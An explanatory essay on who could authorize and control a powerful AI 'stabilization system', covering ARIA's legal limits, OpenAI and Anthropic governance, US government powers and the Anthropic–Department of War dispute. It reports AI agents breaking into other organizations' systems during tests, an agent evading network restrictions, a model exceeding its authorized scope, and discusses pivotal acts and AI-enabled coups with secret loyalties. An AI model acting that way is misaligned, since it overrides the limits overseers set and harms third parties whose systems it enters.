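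The minister cannot use this power until ten years after the Act passed, so closing ARIA before then would take a new Act of Parliament. The transfer would cover only what ARIA owned. Dalrymple's plan would have left the model weights with a separate nonprofit, so dissolving ARIA could have removed the funder and left the operator in place. The regulations can transfer staff contracts to a new employer, but staff could still resign, which could leave a running system without anyone trained to operate it.

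### Standing outside Britain

A stabilization system would affect people everywhere, almost none of whom vote in British elections. In all its work, ARIA must have regard to the benefit of the United Kingdom, through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. The duty's only reference to people elsewhere is a parenthesis that lets ARIA count improvements in the quality of life "in the United Kingdom and elsewhere." A project that greatly helped other countries but not the United Kingdom would fit this duty poorly.

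The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have no seat at ARIA. While the House of Lords was considering the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, Baroness Randerson proposed giving each of them one, and Lord Lansley proposed that the minister's choice of chair appear before a House of Commons committee before taking office. Neither proposal became law. Since Parliament did not give these governments a seat, it seems unlikely that it meant foreign states to share control of the agency.

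Dalrymple wanted Britain to pioneer the work and involve other countries through joint workshops, research visits, working groups and arrangements for sharing safety information. The program would particularly seek partners in countries whose citizens Britain exempts from its security checks on foreign researchers in sensitive fields, which do not include China. This is a normal precaution for a research program, but the partnerships would have grown first among countries that already trusted Britain, while the game-theoretic model is about rivals who do not trust each other.

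Dalrymple proposed that the tools for reading specifications and checking certificates be open to everyone, so that rival governments could verify one another's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. In a footnote, he added that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, might let parties who distrust each other do this while keeping their models private. The method still takes a lot of computing. If it worked, Chinese officials could check a British system, but they would still have no vote on its specification.

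The present law gives ARIA one limited way to share control with people from other countries. ARIA may delegate any of its functions to a committee made up entirely of outsiders, so it could appoint members from 20 countries and let them decide whether to launch a system that ARIA owned. But ARIA would set the terms of the delegation and could presumably withdraw it. A minister could also cite national security and direct ARIA to ignore the committee's decision, and the foreign members would have no formal power to resist. Britain would have to change the Act, and probably sign a treaty as well, to give other countries a vote that a British minister could not cancel.

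## A single AI company: OpenAI and Anthropic

ARIA had a budget and answered to a minister, but it had no powerful AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, employ many of the people who train the leading models, and they control the computers that run those models. If anyone learns to build a stabilization system in the next few years, one of these two San Francisco companies could plausibly have it running before a parliament could agree on its specification.

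OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Our principles* that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI and that AI companies should not make them alone (Altman, 2026). He named no such process, so for now the decision to authorize a stabilization system would fall to whoever controls the company.

### Who could stop OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a large business under the nonprofit's oversight. Its first restructuring plan would have ended that oversight, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep it. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI accepted in return for Delaware's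 agreement not to object.

The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he attends its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, welcomed this condition as a critical foundation.

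The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In principle, a few people with no duty to investors could therefore refuse to authorize a launch.

It is less clear that they could end one. Both states describe a power to stop the release of models, but OpenAI could run the system without releasing it. ARIA's plan for a separate institution has the same gap. The approval right may close the gap at OpenAI, since the committee also oversees development and deployment, but that depends on a contract between two bodies that share most of their leaders. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board, but the others could all serve on both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)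 reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Outside OpenAI, the attorneys general have the best claim to hold the company to account. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiary. The Delaware attorney general therefore represents even a factory owner in Vietnam in this matter, but is elected only by the voters of a state with about a million people.

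California's attorney general can meet senior staff every quarter, hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions, and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. It must also announce in advance any material change to the safety committee's authority. But the memorandum doesn't require notice before OpenAI launches a system, however powerful, and it gives California no direct power to switch one off. The state would have to persuade a judge that the launch broke a promise or breached the nonprofit's duties.

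That argument would depend partly on the wording of the mission. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This commitment would matter a great deal if a rival reached a stabilization system first.

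OpenAI's promise to help a rival left OpenAI to judge whether the rival was close enough, careful enough and suitably aligned, and it left the terms of that help to case-by-case agreements. A company that wanted to keep racing could always decide that its rival wasn't careful enough. Still, the promise would have been useful if OpenAI meant it, because it would have merged two competing projects when competition was most dangerous.

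OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap. Altman's 2026 principles omit the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI had abandoned it. That conclusion may be too strong, because OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026 and its memorandum with California obliges it to publish the document. Delaware secured a stronger commitment, that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But Altman now expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

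### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its most drastic power, dismissing the CEO, once. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. The episode started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

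The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, found that the board had acted within its authority and had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety. The board might have kept the support of more staff if it could have pointed to a specific danger.

But the directors had all the legal power they needed, and they lost anyway because they could not run the company without its employees. A board that ordered a stabilization system shut down would also depend on the company's engineers to do it. If the engineers thought the order mistaken, or held shares that would lose most of their value, they could refuse and wait for the board to give in. The 2025 conditions strengthen the nonprofit's legal rights but don't give it a second team that could take over the machines.

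### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's seven founders set up a different arrangement, which became fully public when the company prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold another special share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public.

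The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) attributes four of the seven board seats to the trust. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees choose three directors directly and nominate a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The shareholders, among whom the founders always have a majority, elect the other three.

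Suppose the three directors chosen by the trust wanted to stop a launch and the three chosen by the founders wanted to go ahead. The seventh director, whom both sides had to accept beforehand, would decide. This is a sensible way to pick an arbitrator, but it means the trust cannot stop the company by itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the board.

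Few people are involved. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC and that the trust should have five trustees. If both groups decide by simple majority, three trustees and four founders would together choose the whole board.

The trustees' powers are not permanent. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust after the stock listing. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff could use this formal procedure to do something similar to what OpenAI's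 staff did when they overturned a board decision by threatening to resign, but only if the founders join them.

That may be wise, since a board that has lost both the founders and the staff can do little. But with a stabilization system, the people who built and operate it could jointly overrule the board that is supposed to restrain them.

People outside Anthropic have no firm legal means of holding it to its mission. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty because they are not allowed to weigh profit against safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce Anthropic's balancing duty. A hospital that lost power because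 of Anthropic's system might sue for damages, but it could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

### Pausing, and promising to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a careful company that pauses while careless ones continue may only give them the lead. But if two companies with equally good models both adopted the new rule, neither would have to pause.

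Both companies did stop some of their work later that year, after accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

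These tests used ordinary AI agents with nothing like a proof of safety, so they reveal little about how a verified system would behave, but more about its potential operators. Two of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to contain their own experiments, and in one case the victim reported the attack before the company had identified the attacker. An authorizer that relied on such an operator for information might learn of a failure from the people it had harmed.

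OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and had held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

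So a company can stop quickly, and at considerable cost, when its managers are alarmed. The same managers also decide when to start again. They were halting research and a product launch, which customers can do without for a month. Deciding to switch off a system that was containing dangerous AI would be much harder, and managers get no practice at that from these pauses.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that spending an extra year or two on making AI safe could greatly reduce the danger. Without waiting for others, Anthropic committed to one of his proposals, placing outside evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

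Accountability requires seeing what a company is doing, judging it, and imposing consequences. Embedded evaluators could do the first without depending on the company's reports, and perhaps the second. They could not impose consequences unless somebody gave their findings legal force, and so far no one has. A voluntary White House accord that both companies signed later that month added outside auditors but no legal duty to obey them.

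The rest of Amodei's plan depends on other companies. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will not slow down on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own AI development. Amodei made a broader promise on November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports his promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. It's hard to see how Anthropic could keep that promise without at some point slowing down on its own. Investors who read the prospectus may reasonably believe that it won't slow down on its own, and a later chief executive could drop the promise without asking anyone.

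The listing probably changes less than it seems to, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust and so cannot force a launch. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees, whose wealth is largely in stock.

### When the company changes hands

A stabilization system might have to run for decades, and few technology companies keep the same owners and leaders that long. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules about who controls the company after its owners or leaders change.

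| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger | The nonprofit must approve it in writing and give California 21 days' notice first | The board must approve a merger and the shareholders must vote for it, so the founders can block it |
| New chief executive | The company's board chooses, and the nonprofit can replace that board | The board chooses, and the trust can change only the directors it elects |
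| Departure of most founders | The nonprofit's powers do not depend on them | Their special share lapses, and the trust becomes the main power |
| Insolvency | The nonprofit could lose the shares that give it control | The trust and the founders could lose theirs |

A hostile buyer would be unlikely to take over either company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure makes it harder for a buyer to force a merger or for shareholders to remove directors. But if the nonprofit's directors agreed to sell OpenAI to a buyer with other plans for a stabilization system, California would have three weeks to study the sale and go to court. That is little time to review a merger of this size, and especially little to examine a safety specification.

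Anthropic has planned furthest ahead for the loss of its founders. After most of them have gone and their share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). With seven directors in three groups, electing a new majority would take at least two rounds. Anthropic has also considered the possibility that someone who does not share its mission gets hold of the trust's special share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but this protection is weak because the new holder could choose most of the directors and few people outside could sue them.

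If the founders left, the trust would also be in charge of a company it had never managed. Altman's dismissal suggests that a board in this position needs the staff's confidence before the crisis. thezvi thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

Insolvency currently looks remote for Anthropic. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and the share sale and a related private placement raised roughly another $105 billion. But The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly four times the combined sum. About $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for its computers.

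If Anthropic went bankrupt, its unusual governance might not survive. The trust and the founders get their powers from special shares, and a bankruptcy court can approve a reorganization that cancels those shares. OpenAI's nonprofit has the same problem because its control of the company also depends on a special class of stock. The court would mainly try to repay creditors, who would want the highest price for the model weights. The highest bidder might want to use the system for purposes that its specification ruled out.

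Another difficulty is that Anthropic rents much of its computing power. According to thezvi, who quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud service, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. A stabilization system that ran on these machines would depend on companies that develop AI themselves, and it would probably have to restrain at least one of them. Google could not lawfully break its contract arbitrarily, but its technicians could stop the system faster than Anthropic's trustees could replace a director.

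None of these rules provides for another operator. They determine who would own or direct the company, on the assumption that it will keep running whatever it has built. That is enough for most products. But if the company's staff walked out or its security failed, a second organization with the necessary skill would have to take over, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly committed to preparing one.

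### Whether to act before governments agree

All this matters more if a company plans to use its system on people who have not consented. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, for instance by hacking into rivals' computers or destroying their hardware. Critch has proposed pivotal processes as an alternative to such pivotal acts.

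In Critch's view, the plan harms both outsiders' trust in the laboratory and the laboratory's own safety culture. A rival that learns of the plan has good reason to hide its work and speed up, and a government has good reason to seize the laboratory or build its own. Safety culture suffers because careful engineering depends on people who admit mistakes and let outsiders check their work, and both become harder in an organization that expects to overpower everyone else. Employees also have to wonder which of their colleagues will give the orders when the plan is carried out.

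Critch disagreed that the leading group would have no other choice. An AI able to disable every rival could also help produce convincing evidence of the danger, and governments could then regulate the hardware themselves. That would be slower, but the laboratory would not have to attack anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, doubted there would be time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that about two years after the leading project can build an AI able to destroy the world, several others will be able to as well, so keeping one's own AI safe or declining to build it doesn't help for long. He thought one group must stop the rest from finishing while few have the technology, and that no mild, uncontroversial act would be enough to do this. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares doubted that frightening evidence would move governments to act. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture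 Much* (2022), he pointed out that the world had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic had killed millions.

The two sides disagree mainly about what governments would do with good evidence and a year or two of warning. The events of 2026 offer some support for both. After AI agents broke into several organizations, the American government obtained a voluntary accord, which is roughly the weak response Soares would have predicted. But the companies interrupted valuable work, and one of their leaders asked the whole industry to slow down, so the warnings changed behavior to some extent.

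Yudkowsky's argument also requires a group that is both careful and well ahead, and no company clearly qualifies. The accidents of 2026 are evidence that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is careful enough. thezvi thought that Anthropic had fallen behind during the summer, had regained first place by the time of its prospectus, and would keep it at least until OpenAI's next models arrived. A company that could not count on staying ahead for more than a few months would have to launch its system almost as soon as it worked, with little time to check the world model. Its rivals might be weeks away from launching their own. If several groups feel entitled to act alone, the most overconfident of them is likely to move first.

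Anthropic's revised policy on pausing complicates both arguments. It supports Yudkowsky's fear that competition leaves little room for restraint, but it also shows that competition has made a group that set out to be careful less cautious. That makes it risky to count on any company still being careful at the decisive moment.

A guaranteed-safe system would partly answer Critch, because rivals who could check the proof would not have to guess what it might do to them. But they would still know that someone else had decided what it would do. Altman seems to understand how this looks to outsiders. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the solution was for no one to have the ring.

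In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares called on governments to stop the development of superhuman AI by treaty, and they do not now ask any company to go ahead. Their earlier argument still has force only if a careful group has a working system, catastrophe is close, and governments have seen the evidence and done nothing. Even then, the company would probably not be able to act alone for long, because its offices, staff and many of its computers are in the United States. The US government has already clashed with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and it would be unlikely to leave such a system under private control.

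## A national government in control of a company's system: the United States

If an American company were running a stabilization system, the US government could take control of the system without having built any of it. The government could buy it, order the company to supply it, declare parts of it secret, or seize it. Some of these routes would make the government the operator, while others would only give it power over the company, which would keep running the system.

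### From a contract to a takeover

A contract gives the government only what the company agrees to sell, and the company can attach conditions or refuse. If the government pays to use the model over the internet, the company still runs it and can cut off access. If the government buys a copy for its own computers, it can become the operator.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. The government could use it to get computing power, and perhaps the model itself, ahead of other customers. It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to remove a company's conditions. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are regular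 terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it has never sold. The government could answer that Congress wrote the Act for emergencies and did not mean to let suppliers avoid it through their own terms of sale. No court has settled this. The Act doesn't cover employment contracts, so the president could not use it to make engineers stay.

Classification controls who may know about a system. The president can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. Once a company does secret work for the government, officials can exclude foreign staff, outside evaluators and any director without a security clearance from it. They probably could not classify a model that a company had built with its own money. Under a law passed by Congress, nuclear weapon design information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, but Congress has passed no such law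 for AI. In 1979 the government used the nuclear law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

Outright takeover has the clearest precedent against it. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress could give a president that power, as it did in a 1916 law passed the year before the United States entered the First World War. President Wilson used the law to run the railroads for 26 months before the government handed them back. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes, and that payment would be large for a company like Anthropic,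 which investors valued at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over two contract terms tested whether a supplier can veto a government's use of its product. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted Claude for a new military platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its limits on use with permission for "all lawful uses."

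According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

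Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He told them that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and he gave them three days to accept the department's terms. If they refused, he said, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to buy from and the second that the department cannot do without it.

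Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next day his under secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say they were "very close" to a deal.

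Anthropic's veto was weaker than Hegseth implied. The company's limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. Once Claude was on military systems, Anthropic could not monitor its use, alter it or shut it down. Michael at first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude or withhold the next version, but it had no practical control over the copy it had already delivered. A government with a copy of a stabilization system could likewise ignore the company's conditions until the world model went out of date and the government needed the engineers again.

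### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
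| The department's failure to follow the required procedure | Unlawful | A harmless error |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its opinions. Anthropic won most of its claims, but Lin rejected its argument that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. A president apparently has more freedom to stop buying from a company than Truman had to seize one.

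The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was far more deferential to the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

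The majority also worried that nobody can fully predict an AI model. At the hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box," while Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A guaranteed-safe system would weaken the black-box argument, because the department could check the certificate itself. But a limit written into a verified specification would restrain the department far more than a contract clause would, so the two sides would probably fight over who could rewrite the specification.

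The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects courts to restrain a state that runs a stabilization system. The government could describe the whole acute risk period, which might last for decades, as an emergency.

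Both rulings remain in effect for now. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the department may exclude Claude from its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The department had expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

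Other parts of the public sector still want Anthropic's products. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on December 1 that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds software flaws, through Amazon's government cloud service. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months.

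Both sides have reasonable concerns. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On the other side, seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

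OpenAI's contracts with the department make the dispute harder to interpret. The company says they rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Either OpenAI's limits add little to what the law already forbids, or the department accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it refused from Anthropic.

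Either way, Anthropic decided only what it would sell, and the department went to other suppliers. If only one company had a working stabilization system, its refusal would matter much more, and the government would have a much stronger reason to try to compel it.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding." It does not require a company to ask anyone's permission before launching a system.

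Five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure among those it will consult. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

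This task force could grow into an authorizer, but it would not be independent at first. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and that Emil Michael is among its leaders. It is supposed to find better ways to respond to AI incidents under existing law, so it may not ask Congress for new powers. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," a belief that leads players in Dalrymple's game to race.

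Federal testing of new models is voluntary too. An executive order in June assigned the tests to the National Security Agency. California has been more forceful. On November 16, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the company's testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

### The case for a national operator

A stabilization system would need powers that a government has and no company can lawfully have. A government can make sabotage a crime, send inspectors into a data center and arrest someone who trains a forbidden model. A company that disabled a rival's computers would be committing a crime.

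A government can probably also guard the system better than a company can. It can vet staff for years, post soldiers at the site and use its intelligence agencies to look for foreign spies. The US government has failed at this before, most famously when Soviet agents stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But OpenAI and Anthropic failed to keep their own test agents out of other people's computers. A government is also much less likely than a company to go bankrupt.

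Federal agencies began removing Claude within hours of Trump's post on February 27. That speed would be very useful if the system's world model had just failed and someone had to order the backup to take over. But Michael's memo justifying the designation is dated three days after Hegseth announced it, which is less reassuring.

The United States already operates one system designed for decisions this fast. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, without the consent of Congress, the secretary of defense or any general. He identifies himself with a code, and the military transmits the order to the crews. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, which might leave him ten minutes to decide. The president's sole authority began partly as a check on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade his commanders to drop another atomic bomb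 without his express permission.

Officers further down the chain of command confirm that the order is genuine, but they have no say in whether it is wise. They must refuse an illegal order, though it is unclear how that would work. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

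Most decisions about a stabilization system, including approving its specification, launching it and renewing its term, could wait for a second person's consent. An emergency stop might be needed within ten minutes, and one official could reasonably have the power to order it, provided that a safe backup existed. Sole authority would also be more dangerous over such a system than over nuclear weapons. A president who misused nuclear weapons would invite retaliation and could not use them to win an election, but he might be able to win one using a system with access to the world's computers.

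### What a president could do with exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and enough of them can stop the attempt by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it passed every test but later served one person. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The group could use that advantage to gain power step by step until nobody could stop it.

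Exclusive access is the most direct danger with a stabilization system. Suppose its specification allows it to shut down any data center hosting dangerous AI, and the president's staff maintain the list of what counts as dangerous. A month before an election, they could add the software the opposition uses to reach voters. The verifier would detect no violation, because the system would be doing what its specification allows.

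Davidson and his coauthors want AI companies to write and enforce rules against such misuse, have their models audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

A guaranteed-safe system should be easier to audit for secret loyalties, because outsiders can read its specification unless the government has classified it. Buying from several suppliers would be much harder, since there might be only one working system. Congress and the courts could still have their own experts and copy of the proof checker. Anthropic insisted on two contract limits, covering domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are both obvious tools for a coup, and the government excluded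 the company for doing so.

### Americans and everyone else

A president who ran a stabilization system would be accountable at home. Congress can summon officials, withhold money and impeach. Judges can strike down unlawful orders, as Judge Lin did, and voters can choose someone else. Secrecy would weaken these checks, because only a few members of Congress might know what the system was doing.

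The president's veto would weaken it further. If Congress passed a bill to shut the system down and the president vetoed it, both houses would need two-thirds majorities to override him. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block the override and keep the system running.

Succession is the strongest part of the American arrangement. The law specifies who takes over if a president dies and when each term ends. Control of nuclear weapons passes to the new president at noon on Inauguration Day, while the crews stay at their posts. But a successor can reverse course. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A system that ran for 20 years would go through five presidential elections, and any of the winners might want a different specification. The arrangement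 also depends on the outgoing president agreeing to leave, and Davidson and his coauthors fear that a president with exclusive access might refuse.

About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and have almost none of these protections. They cannot vote for the president or Congress. The Supreme Court wrote in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Even Anthropic, in a dispute that nearly cost it much of its government business, tried to protect only Americans from mass surveillance. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

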